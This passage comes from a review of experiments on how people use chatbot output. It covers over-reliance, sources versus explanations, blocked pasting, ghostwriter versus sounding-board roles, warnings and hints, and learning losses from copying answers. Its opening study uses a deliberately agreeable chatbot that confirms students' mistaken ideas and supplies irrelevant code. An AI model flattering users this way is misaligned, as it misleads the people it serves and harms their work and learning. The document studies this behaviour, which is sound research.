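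To understand the difference, the researchers divided each session into stretches of work on a single goal and sorted these into five categories:

- In *over-reliance*, the student asked a question based on a mistaken idea, the chatbot confirmed it, and the student acted on the reply.
- In *under-reliance*, the chatbot gave helpful advice and the student ignored it.
- In *appropriate reliance on the chatbot*, the student acted on helpful advice.
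- In *appropriate reliance on self*, the chatbot confirmed a mistaken idea and the student rightly ignored it.
- In *conceptual* work, the student asked for an explanation and did not change the program.

Two researchers separately coded a sample of the sessions and agreed well beyond chance (kappa 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement). Students asked mistaken questions at similar rates with both chatbots and relied on both about equally often, but they spent significantly more of their time over-relying on the agreeable one.

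That last result is close to true by definition, because a stretch of work could count as over-reliance only if the chatbot confirmed a mistake, and one of the chatbots was designed to do so. The difference in the finished programs is better evidence of harm, but it does not isolate the effect of an agreeable manner. The agreeable chatbot also gave less accurate answers to mistaken questions, and the other chatbot had an unusual advantage because a separate model with access to the solutions had identified the student's misconceptions for it.

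Students relied on the two chatbots equally often, although one was much less helpful. They apparently did not notice the difference enough to adjust. In interviews, only seven of the 24 students described a difference related to how agreeable the chatbots were. Some blamed themselves instead. One student thought they had done worse with the agreeable chatbot because they had asked it poor questions.

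One student's session shows how integration can fail. The student asked the agreeable chatbot about a mistaken idea, and it confirmed the idea and supplied irrelevant code. The student then spent several rounds trying to make the code run. In a log, this would look like integration, because the student contributed their own idea, asked questions and revised the code.

Another student made the opposite mistake and rejected a correct explanation. The corrective chatbot explained that a model was overfitting, meaning it fit its training data too closely to work well on new data. The student did not believe this and left the problem unfixed.

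Combining chatbot text with one's own knowledge therefore helps only if that knowledge is sound or the person has another way to test it. In the library example, Carla improved the memo because she read the accounts correctly. If she had misread them and asked an agreeable chatbot to confirm her figure, she could have replaced a correct staffing cost with a wrong one.

### What made people reject wrong answers

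Kim and colleagues tested whether the form of a chatbot's reply affects how people use it. They gave 308 Americans eight questions with two possible answers, along with replies from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Four of the eight replies were wrong. Some replies contained only an answer, while others added an explanation, links to three sources, or both. The explanations came from ChatGPT and the sources from Perplexity, an AI search engine.

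The table's first two columns of figures give the share of questions people answered correctly. The last two are weighted averages for a chatbot that is right 50% or 90% of the time, assuming people would treat its replies the same way.

| Theta's reply | Theta right | Theta wrong | Average if right 50% of the time | Average if right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
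| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone made them more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones, so replies with only sources were best when Theta was wrong half the time. For a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, adding an explanation would have been better, because persuading people to accept right answers would matter more than helping them reject the few wrong ones. Kim and colleagues also point out that sources alone could lower overall accuracy if a chatbot is much more accurate than its users.

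In every row, the participants did worse than someone who always copied a chatbot that was right 90% of the time would. This is partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test got right. Many of the wrong answers also seemed more plausible than the right ones. When Theta gave only an answer, people agreed with 78% of its wrong answers and 67% of its right ones. Some of the agreement with wrong answers must therefore reflect what people already thought, but we can't tell how much because the experiment had no group without Theta.

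Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not click. The people who clicked may have been more careful or more doubtful to begin with. They still answered incorrectly 63% of the time, although the sources were real and mostly accurate. People in the think-aloud study checked sources more often, in 30 of the 47 cases where ChatGPT supplied them. They may have been more diligent because a researcher was watching, so small observed studies could overestimate how much people check at home.

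Some of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of just under half. People rejected wrong answers only 30.3% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction like this, compared with 16.7% when it did not. But contradictions occurred in the replies to just three of the 12 questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference.

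#### Time, money and feedback

Shaw and Nave's other two experiments tested whether the conditions of the work mattered. In the second, 228 of 485 participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for people without a limit. The time limit lowered accuracy but did not clearly make people accept more wrong answers. But each puzzle was short, so this is weak evidence about work such as trip planning, where checking an answer can take several minutes.

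In the first two experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its advice. People who did well on a short reasoning test were less likely to follow wrong advice in the first experiment, but scores on the test did not predict how often people followed the chatbot in the second.

In the third experiment, 238 of 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers more than twice as often as the other participants did, and its right answers less often. The table uses these rates as *d* and *b*, which assumes that everyone who rejected a wrong answer then found the right one, so the true break-even points are somewhat lower.

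| Third experiment | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Highest possible break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewards or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.62 |
| Rewards and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 0.84 |

On these figures, rewards and feedback meant that people's own judgment was still worth using when the chatbot was considerably better. But they also made people better at the puzzles. On the one puzzle each participant did without the chatbot, accuracy was 64.2% with rewards and feedback and 42.4% without. On puzzles where the chatbot was set to be wrong, accuracy was 45.5% with them and 30.7% without. The gap between working alone and having a wrong chatbot was therefore larger with rewards and feedback, at about 19 percentage points instead of 12. People may have rejected more wrong answers mainly because they solved more of the puzzles, rather than because they became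 better at spotting a bad reply.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which also showed that the chatbot was often wrong. In most work, feedback is slower or never comes. Ana, for example, might not learn that her figure for the staffing cost was too low until the library had started opening on Sundays.

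## Experiments that controlled how people could use the output

People who choose to paste a chatbot's text may differ from those who choose to check it, so researchers get a fairer comparison by randomly assigning how people use the chatbot. If some people are randomly given a finished draft and others only comments, a clear difference in their work probably comes from how they used the chatbot.

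Randomizing access to a model does not control how people use it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes a trial that randomized access to a model for writing an essay. The essays of heavy users formed a small cluster of similar texts, while those of people who asked only for advice, or used the model like a search engine, were closer to essays written without it. But because participants chose how to use the model, heavy and light users may have written differently even without it.

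Controlling how people use the output has a drawback, because one restriction usually changes several things. For example, blocking copy and paste also slows down every question people ask the chatbot.

### Blocking copy and paste

Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, accidentally blocked pasting in a study of whether a chatbot helps students learn to program. They recruited 107 students at a German university, nearly all of them new to Python. Each student took a 20-question test, spent 45 minutes on lessons with 24 exercises, and then took a similar test. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT during the lessons but not during the tests. Students earned a euro for each question they solved in the final test, which gave them a reason to learn from the exercises and not just finish them.

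During the experiment, the researchers noticed that the laboratory's software had disabled copy and paste. Students had to type each exercise into the chat and retype any code it produced, and some made mistakes. Three weeks later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 69 other students and enabled copy and paste for everyone.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy and paste blocked** | | |
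| Exercises solved during the lessons | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Improvement from first to final test | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| **Copy and paste enabled** | | |
| Exercises solved during the lessons | 14.3 | 18.0 |
| Improvement from first to final test | 4.2 | 5.0 |

Both experiments mainly measured learning rather than the quality of finished work. The final test measured what students could do alone, and neither experiment found a clear effect of the chatbot on it. The exercises are closer to finished work, and the chatbot made a clear difference to them only when students could paste. ChatGPT could solve all 24 exercises if given their text, so pasting everything would have produced a perfect score. Students averaged 18, perhaps because many were trying to learn.

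With copy and paste enabled, students who had the chatbot sent it an average of 7.71 messages, up from 4.45 before. Requests for solutions rose from about 1.9 to 4.9 per student, while requests for explanations stayed at about 1.4. In the second experiment, students sent 42% of their requests for solutions before attempting the exercise.

Lehmann and colleagues then estimated what pasting did to learning by comparing the students who had the chatbot in the two experiments. Those who could paste solved 1.73 more exercises, and each extra exercise went with about 0.67 more correct answers in the final test. But among students who had solved the same number of exercises, those who could paste got 1.41 fewer answers right. The two effects nearly cancel:

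1.73 × 0.67 − 1.41 ≈ −0.25

The researchers conclude that pasting let students cover more topics but understand each one less. However, a pasted solution counts as a solved exercise even if the student didn't read it, so students may have skipped some of the extra topics. That would also make their understanding look worse.

This comparison is weaker than the ones between students with and without the chatbot because the ability to paste was not randomly assigned. Both experiments drew students from the same pool and used the same laboratory, and students without the chatbot performed similarly in both, so a large pre-existing difference between the groups is unlikely. But a trial that randomly allowed half of the students to paste would have been more convincing.

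Students with the chatbot also overestimated how much they had learned. On a five-point scale, they rated their progress about a third of a point higher than their test results would explain.

#### When ChatGPT was down

Lehmann and colleagues also studied 113 students in two graduate programming courses, where ChatGPT outages limited its use for reasons unrelated to the students. They compared the code each student submitted with 50 ChatGPT solutions to the same question. Code identical to a ChatGPT solution was associated with a grade 0.18 higher on that question, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each earlier answer that matched ChatGPT's was associated with a grade 0.02 lower on later questions.

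The first figure may exaggerate the benefit of copying, because correct answers to simple programming questions often look alike whoever wrote them. The researchers therefore used the interruptions to estimate the effects again. The estimated loss on later questions grew to 0.06 per copied answer, while the benefit on the current question disappeared. But the new estimate for the current question ranges from a loss of 1.45 to a gain of 0.75, which is wider than the whole grading scale, so it cannot show whether copying improved the submitted work. The size of the later loss is also doubtful, because it implies that ten copied answers would lower the next grade by 0.6, when the average grade was 0.95.

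### A ghostwriter or a critic

*Large Language Model in Creative Work* (Chen and Chan, 2024) measured finished work more directly. Experts and nonexperts wrote advertisements with or without a language model. The model either produced most of the text, as a "ghostwriter", or commented on what the person had written, as a "sounding board". The researchers then ran the advertisements on major social media platforms and counted clicks.

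Nonexperts wrote better advertisements when they used the model as a sounding board, which narrowed the gap between them and the experts. Using it as a ghostwriter gave no significant benefit overall and made the experts' advertisements worse. They were worse than with no AI, according to *Harnessing Abundance* (2026), which reviews the experiment.

Chen and Chan attribute the harm to *anchoring*, in which people stay too close to whatever they see first. Their analysis of the texts supports this. *Harnessing Abundance* reports that people with the ghostwriter revised their drafts less, and that their advertisements were the most alike. With the sounding board, nonexperts' advertisements became closer in meaning to experts'.

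Anchoring would explain how experts could improve every draft they received and still do worse than they would have alone. Suppose an expert's own advertisement would get 70 clicks and the ghostwriter's draft would get 50. If the expert edits the draft and it gets 60, the editing helped, but the result is still ten clicks short of what the expert would have got alone. So the fact that the ghostwriter harmed experts' work is not evidence that they should have edited less. They may have needed to edit much more, or to start from a blank page.

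People with the sounding board had less finished text to copy, but they also had to write a first draft and received criticism. Any of these differences could have helped the nonexperts. Clicks are a useful measure because they come from real readers rather than graders, but an advertisement can attract clicks by exaggerating, and counting clicks would not reveal false claims about the product.

Other evidence favours longer drafts. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) summarizes 2024 work by Dhillon and colleagues, in which suggesting whole paragraphs improved writing quality and productivity, while suggesting single sentences did not improve quality. The paragraphs also left writers less satisfied and feeling less ownership of the text. A suggested paragraph probably helps most when it is better than what the person would have written,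 which may be why a ghostwriter harmed experts in advertising.

### Rewriting an idea or asking about it

Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, compared more ways of working. They asked 486 people to invent a new use for a feature of a car, such as its cameras or lights, and randomly assigned them to one of five conditions. Four used the same OpenAI model, GPT-4.1:

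- In the *rewriting* condition, people wrote an idea of at most ten words. The model rewrote and expanded it, and they could edit the result.
- In the *question* condition, the model offered facts and analogies, then asked questions that made people develop the idea themselves.
- In the *suggestion* condition, it offered ready-made alternatives and possible additions, and people did the rewriting.
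- In the *ordinary chat* condition, people could ask it for anything and paste the reply.

The fifth group had no chatbot. Four people from a car manufacturer's innovation department rated each idea for originality and usefulness. The researchers measured variety by how much each idea differed in meaning from the others in its group.

| Condition | Quality | Variety | Sense of ownership (1 to 7) | Mental effort (0 to 100) |
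|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Ordinary chat | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| No chatbot | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |

Only the rewriting and questions conditions clearly improved quality over having no chatbot. Rewriting scored slightly higher than questions, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers read 20 conversations from each chatbot condition, and in 90% of the rewriting conversations, people accepted the model's version without developing it further. So people who mostly accepted finished text put in the least effort, but their ideas were at least as good as those of people who did much of the thinking themselves.

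However, the model's rewriting made people's ideas more alike, whereas questions made them more varied. One person, for example, first proposed using car cameras for video calls, then developed the idea into a security system after the model mentioned that the cameras worked in the dark. People who developed their ideas more deeply also had more varied ideas, but not clearly better ones.

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with 640 people, who invented a product for university students that would cost less than £40. Students rated the ideas. Rewriting and questions again improved quality, this time by similar amounts, about half a standard deviation each. Suggestions and ordinary chat again made no clear difference. Rewriting in several steps, with people choosing among versions, also improved quality, and it reduced variety less than rewriting in one step did.

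In these two experiments, the same model helped in some conditions and not in others, which is good evidence that how people use a model can matter as much as whether they have it. The experiments do not show that accepting the model's text is better than editing it. The researchers wrote and tested the instructions to the model in the rewriting condition, while people with ordinary chat had to write their own, and better instructions may explain much of the rewriting condition's advantage. The ideas were also short proposals without facts to check, so errors like those Carla found in the library's draft were very unlikely.

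### Three short replies or unlimited help

A simpler restriction is to let people use the chatbot less. Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, a pilot with 24 students at an American university. The students wrote at least 300 words on whether colleges should encourage people to study what interests them rather than what leads to jobs. Eight students had no chatbot, eight had unlimited access, and eight could send the chatbot only three messages and received general guidance in replies of at most 100 words. Two consultants from the university's writing centre graded the essays.

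| | No chatbot | Limited | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 88.66% | 88.39% | 89.38% |
| Similarity to the chatbot's replies (0 to 1) | – | 0.444 | 0.552 |
| Average messages sent | – | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Minutes spent writing | 22.5 | 27.8 | 30.4 |
| Would submit the essay as their own work | – | 62.5% | 25% |

The grades are almost identical, but eight people per group are far too few to show that the restriction made no difference. With groups that small, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large for a change in how people use a chatbot. The average gain from generative AI in the 2026 synthesis by Vaccaro and colleagues was 0.53 standard deviations. A study of this size would miss an effect that large about five times out of six, and detecting it reliably would take nearly 60 people per group.

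Christenson and colleagues do not report how much grades varied within each group. If the standard deviation was five percentage points, the one-point difference between the limited and unlimited groups would be consistent with anything from a benefit of about six points for unlimited access to a harm of about four. The essays also scored close to the maximum, which left little room for a chatbot to improve them. They acknowledge that they could have detected only very large effects on quality.

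The same caution applies to the observed differences. The gap in similarity could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The ownership percentages represent five of the eight students under the restriction and two of the eight with unlimited access. If the restriction had no effect, a gap at least that large would still appear in about 31% of such experiments. The other six students with unlimited access were unsure whether they would submit the essay as their own, but some of them may have doubted its quality rather than who had written it.

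Most students in both groups started writing before they opened the chatbot. Students with limited access used a larger share of their messages for major revisions, while those with unlimited access used more for small corrections. This suggests that a limit might encourage people to save the chatbot for important problems. A larger trial could test this, but it would need to separate the effect of the message limit from that of the instruction to give only general guidance, because a student who receives 100 words of advice has little to paste, however many messages they can send.

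### Warnings, highlighting and hints

Designs that make people stop and think before they accept an answer are known as *cognitive forcing*. Asking for a person's own answer first is one example. In the LSAT experiment, Bo and colleagues had everyone do this, so the results cannot show whether it helped. What they varied was the form of the advice. They randomly assigned 400 people to one of four conditions:

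- *Plain advice* gave an answer with an explanation.
- *Disclaimer* added a sentence reminding people to verify the information.
- *Highlighting* marked in red or pink the words to which the model had given a low probability.
- *Hints* argued for an answer without stating it, so people had to work out which one it meant.

On their own, people answered 36.0% of the LSAT questions correctly. Advice that was right half the time raised this to 46.1%, still well below the 62.1% they could have reached by choosing the correct answer whenever either they or the advice had it.

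The next table covers cases in which the person's first answer differed from the advice. Its last two columns show how often people would correctly follow or reject the advice if it were right 50% or 90% of the time and people behaved the same way.

| Advice | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Good choices at 50% | Good choices at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 55.0% | 63.8% |
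| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 63.5% | 69.5% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 57.0% | 53.0% |
| Hints | 58% | 63% | 60.5% | 58.5% |

Highlighting and hints both reduced overreliance, but people given them also followed correct advice less often. Those declines could be due to chance. If they are real, hints would be better than plain advice only when the advice is right in less than about 70% of disagreements, and highlighting only when it is right in less than about 56%. Either design could therefore make people worse at using a more accurate chatbot.

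The disclaimer was the only change that seemed to help people both follow right advice and reject wrong advice. With it, people followed right advice at 1.62 times the rate they followed wrong advice, compared with 1.17 times without it. The difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.04), but Bo and colleagues made dozens of comparisons, so a few such results would be likely by chance. None of the three changes clearly affected how many questions people finally got right. Each person also saw only a few disclaimers, and Bo and colleagues warn that people who see the same sentence every day may learn to ignore it.

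#### Estimating how many beans are in a jar

The same participants also estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in photographs of two jars. Here advice counted as good if moving towards it would improve the person's first estimate, even if the advice was not exactly right. The hints gave every step of a calculation except the last.

This task lets people use part of the advice. If someone first guesses 600, sees advice of 800 and settles on 650, they have moved a quarter of the way toward the advice. Bo and colleagues calculated reliance with several cut-offs, from any movement toward the advised figure to adopting nearly all of it.

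Hints produced the clearest trade-off in the experiment. When any movement counted as reliance, people rejected bad advice 43% of the time with hints and 15% with plain advice. But they followed good advice only 67% of the time with hints, compared with 91% with plain advice. Some people may have decided that finishing the calculation wasn't worth the effort and so ignored the advice, whether it was good or bad. Hints also took the most time to use.

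With highlighting, people still moved towards good advice about as often as with plain advice, but fewer adopted it almost completely (30%, compared with 47%). They seem to have compromised between their own estimate and the model's. The disclaimer reduced the rate at which people adopted bad advice almost completely from 32% to 21% and had no clear effect on their use of good advice.

None of this made the estimates clearly better. Across all conditions, people were off by an average of 45.7% before the advice and 47.0% after it. If they had always kept the better of the two figures, the average error would have been 29.0%.

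These results fit the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. Hints make an answer harder to accept without making it much easier to check, so they can discourage people from using good answers as well as bad ones. By contrast, the drawn maze routes and the sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment made wrong answers easier to recognize.

In the LSAT task, seeing the advice raised people's confidence more when they made the wrong choice about whether to follow it than when they made the right one. With the disclaimer, however, confidence rose less among people who followed wrong advice than among those who followed right advice. People rated all three altered forms of advice as less helpful than plain advice. Only highlighting also lowered their ratings of the advice's accuracy and of how confident it had made them. A company that wants its chatbot to seem helpful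 may therefore have little reason to adopt these designs.

### Editing the same draft

Hazra, Majumder and Lee (2025), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, came closer to comparing edits made to a fixed text. In a randomized trial set up like a scientific conference, people with relevant expertise edited abstracts supplied by the researchers, and others reviewed the results. The researchers paid the editors in a way that encouraged them to make each abstract good enough to accept. With minimal revision, abstracts written by AI could become about as acceptable as those written by people.

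How much people edited an abstract depended largely on whether they thought AI had written it, and less on how good it was. Editing on this basis can spoil correct claims in abstracts that seem artificial and leave errors in those that seem human. Because the editors chose how much to revise, the trial does not show what would have happened if they had revised more or less.

None of these trials tests paraphrasing by itself. Their conditions change who writes the first draft, how much text the chatbot supplies or how hard it is to use. No group had to reword a chatbot's text without checking or adding anything, so the trials cannot show whether Ben's memo would be better than Ana's. They also cannot show whether Carla's would be better because she checked the staffing cost or because she reorganized the text.

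A trial could separate these effects by giving everyone the same library memo with a wrong figure in it. One group would reword the memo without changing any claims, a second would check the claims but keep the wording, and a third would do both. Graders would score accuracy and style separately, and score the original memo for comparison.

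## What people can do afterwards without the chatbot

A person can hand in excellent work written with a chatbot and be no better at doing similar work alone, because what they learn depends mostly on what they did themselves.

Suppose two trainees would each score 50 out of 100 for a memo written alone, and a chatbot's draft would score 80. One pastes the draft and gets 80. The other writes a first version, asks the chatbot what is wrong with it, rewrites it, and gets 75. A month later both write a new memo without the chatbot, and the first trainee scores 50 while the second scores 60. A manager who had judged them by their first memos would have wrongly ranked the first trainee higher. Reading those memos more carefully would not have helped, because the text does not show how much of the thinking each trainee did.

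*Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) warns that learners may let a chatbot plan their work, monitor their progress and evaluate the result, as well as supply the wording. Most of the unassisted tests below compare people who practised with a chatbot to people who practised without one, so a lower score among the chatbot users means that they learned less than they might have, not that they lost existing skills.

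### A chatbot that gave answers and one that gave hints

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school different kinds of help with mathematics. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and the practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades.

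The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some students had only their books and notes. Others had GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window. The rest had a tutoring version, whose instructions included the correct solution, common mistakes, and directions to give hints without revealing the answer. For each chatbot, the table shows the average score without a chatbot plus that chatbot's estimated effect.

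| | No chatbot | Ordinary chatbot | Tutoring version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam without help | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, which is 5.4 percentage points or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The tutoring version raised practice scores much more and made no clear difference to exam scores. Because assignment was random, this is good evidence that a chatbot's design affects learning. But the tutoring version both withheld answers and made fewer mistakes, so the exam results alone cannot show which difference mattered.

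Other evidence suggests that the problem was copying. The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that students most often asked the ordinary chatbot, "What is the answer?" When the researchers sent this message ten times for each of 57 practice problems, the chatbot was right only 51% of the time.

The researchers then used the chatbot's mistakes to work out whether students had read the solutions. High school students know arithmetic well, so if they had read the solutions, they should have caught more of the arithmetic errors than the errors in reasoning. But both kinds lowered practice scores by similar amounts. If students had studied the faulty methods and learned them, errors in reasoning should also have lowered scores on the matching exam problems, but they did not clearly do so. The students seem to have neither caught the mistakes nor absorbed them. This evidence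 is indirect, because it comes from comparing problems rather than from watching students copy.

Copying was a sensible way to get practice marks. A student who copied every answer would have got about half of them right, well above the average score without a chatbot, although partial marks make the comparison rough. Students also had little reason to change their approach, because those with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those with the tutoring version wrongly thought they had done better.

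### Developers learning a new library

Adults with programming experience also learned less when they had AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 people who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library of Python code for running several tasks at once. The researchers gave them up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio and told them to work as fast as they could. Everyone could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete, correct code for both programs.

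The assistant did not clearly save time, although everyone with it finished the second program and four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. All of them then took a quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors. People who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01).

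The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. People without the assistant typically ran into three errors while writing their programs, compared with one for people who had it. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learned by resolving these errors. If so, running into fewer errors helped people with the assistant finish, but was also part of why they learned less.

After the experiment, the researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the people with the assistant into six patterns of use:

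| How people used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

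*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) calls the average effect causal but the large differences between patterns of use only descriptive, because people chose how to use the assistant. The highest score comes from only two people.

People in the three higher-scoring patterns averaged 69%, compared with 33% for people in the three lower-scoring ones. So even people who used the assistant to understand the code scored about the same as those who had no AI. They seem to have avoided the loss without gaining anything, at least on this quiz.

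Both the people who asked questions afterwards and those who had the assistant write everything and stopped there submitted the assistant's code, so a similarity score such as retainment would have classed both as copying. People who pasted the code finished faster than those who retyped it, but their quiz scores were not notably different. A person can retype a program without thinking about how it works. Similarly, blocking pasting made little overall difference to how much the German programming students learned.

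### Thinking aloud and asking for the next move

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) studied the link between chatbot use and later performance in larger groups. People recruited online played the end of a board game with a chatbot's help, then played similar positions alone. The researchers excluded skilled players and anyone who did badly on a short test of prompt writing.

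In the first study, 139 people played Connect Four, one puzzle in each condition. Their score was the number of best moves they made, up to three. In the second, 111 people played one Othello puzzle with the chatbot and two without it, and another 100 played all three alone. Othello players try to cover a 64-square board with discs of their own colour, so anyone with more than 32 discs at the end wins.

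The researchers gave the chatbot, GPT-5.5, the best next move at every turn and let it reveal the move if asked. Copying its answers was therefore an excellent strategy while people had access to it, unlike in the experiments with planted errors.

Three language models labelled each message by what the player was doing, with disagreements settled by majority vote. A message could have more than one label. In *thinking aloud*, players explained their reasoning, such as why they would avoid a square that let the opponent block them. In a *solution request*, they asked for the move itself. In a blind check, the labels agreed almost perfectly with a person's for solution requests (kappa 0.94) and less well for thinking aloud (0.62). The researchers then calculated the share of each player's messages that had each label.

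In Connect Four, the 79 people who made at least two best moves without the chatbot had thought aloud more than the 60 who made fewer. When they asked for solutions, they gave their reasoning 8.6% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the weaker players. This first study was exploratory, so Li and colleagues used Othello to test whether the two behaviours again predicted performance. The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

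| Share of a player's Othello messages | Score with the chatbot | Later score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | −0.05 | +0.36 |
| Solution requests | +0.38 | −0.22 |

People who asked the chatbot for moves did better while they had it and worse afterwards. Thinking aloud made no difference to scores with the chatbot but was associated with better scores without it. These relationships are moderate at best. Based on the squared correlations, thinking aloud accounts for about 13% of the variation in players' later ranking, and asking for moves accounts for about 5%.

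Scores with and without the chatbot were negatively correlated (−0.31). Of the 29 people who won with the chatbot's help and finished every game, 11 (38%) met the researchers' standard for doing well alone, compared with 45 (66%) of the 68 who had not won. Choosing players by their assisted games would therefore have worked worse than choosing at random. This is an extreme case, because the assisted score largely measured how closely people followed a chatbot that knew the best move.

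Two of the conversations suggest how the difference might arise. One player asked where to play, then sent "now?" four times, in an exchange that lasted 68 seconds. The player won narrowly, with 33 discs, but averaged only 24 afterwards without the chatbot. Another player proposed a move and explained it, which revealed that they had overlooked captures along a diagonal. The chatbot corrected them, and they finished with 41 discs, then averaged 36 alone. Explaining the move gave the chatbot a mistake to correct, though a chatbot that simply agreed with its users would have left it uncorrected.

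#### Did asking for moves do any harm?

People who played with the chatbot averaged 27.3 discs, compared with 21.5 for those who played without it. In the later games the difference shrank to 0.25 discs, which could easily be due to chance. So using the chatbot did not clearly help or harm later play on average, although people who had used it rated their success in those games higher.

In Othello, people who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages to the chatbot later scored 1.78 discs more without it than people who had never had it, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations. When people were grouped by how often they asked for solutions, no group differed clearly from those who had never had the chatbot. Asking for moves therefore seems to have been associated with missing a chance to improve rather than with getting worse.

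Li and colleagues did not assign anyone to think aloud, so players who explained more might have learned more because they were more attentive, rather than because of what they typed. The researchers checked three signs of skill from before the chatbot became available, including each player's first move, and none explained the result. But the check was weak, because these signs did little to predict the scores of people who played without a chatbot.

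The researchers showed that wording affects the help people get. They rewrote real messages and sent them again. The chatbot gave more direct answers when the messages were rewritten as requests for the next move, and described the board more when they were rewritten as questions about the previous move. Some messages that counted as thinking aloud, such as proposing a square and asking if it was good, also tended to produce a direct answer. Telling people to explain their thinking to a chatbot might therefore achieve little if they only add a guess to a request for the solution.

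### Trials in which later scores rose

Access to AI can also improve people's later work without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes ran a supervised trial with 211 participants. Students who had studied with AI scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on a test without it than students who had studied alone, and a smaller gain remained a week later. Students with AI were more likely to break the rules of the first test, but excluding rule-breakers in different ways still left an estimated gain of between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations.

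*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the gains came mainly from people who had asked the AI to explain concepts. People who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had the AI. The paper also describes trials with 1,222 participants in total, in which AI lowered later performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who requested solutions rather than hints. The average effect was positive in the first case and negative in the second, but in both, people who asked for explanations or hints did better afterwards than those who asked for text or solutions. People chose how to use the AI in both cases.

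*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. The researchers randomly varied the cost of help, but people still chose whether to ask for it, so part of the gap may be because weaker solvers asked more often. People consistently performed better with AI than they did afterwards without it.

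### Better essays without more knowledge

In writing experiments, researchers can grade the essay and separately test what the writer learned. In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 117 university students to work with ChatGPT, a human expert, a set of writing-analysis tools or no extra help. Essay scores improved most with ChatGPT. But the groups did not clearly differ in how much they learned about the topic or how well they could apply that knowledge elsewhere. Their motivation after the task was also similar.

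*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* notes that students with ChatGPT monitored their own progress less than the other groups did. Fan and colleagues warn of "metacognitive laziness", in which people come to avoid the effort of directing and checking their own thinking. The term suggests more harm than the tests found, since the students with ChatGPT did not clearly learn less than the others. But with about 29 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, so it would probably have missed a loss as large as the one in the Turkish exams.

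A semester-long study is more likely than a single session to show whether editing with a chatbot makes people better writers. *A Cynical Pilot Study on AI-Assisted University Student Writing Development* (Thomas and Huntley, 2026) followed 93 first-year students in Japan who were learning English. The students wrote five short drafts in class without help, then revised each one. One group used a checklist on their own, and the other used the same checklist to ask ChatGPT for feedback.

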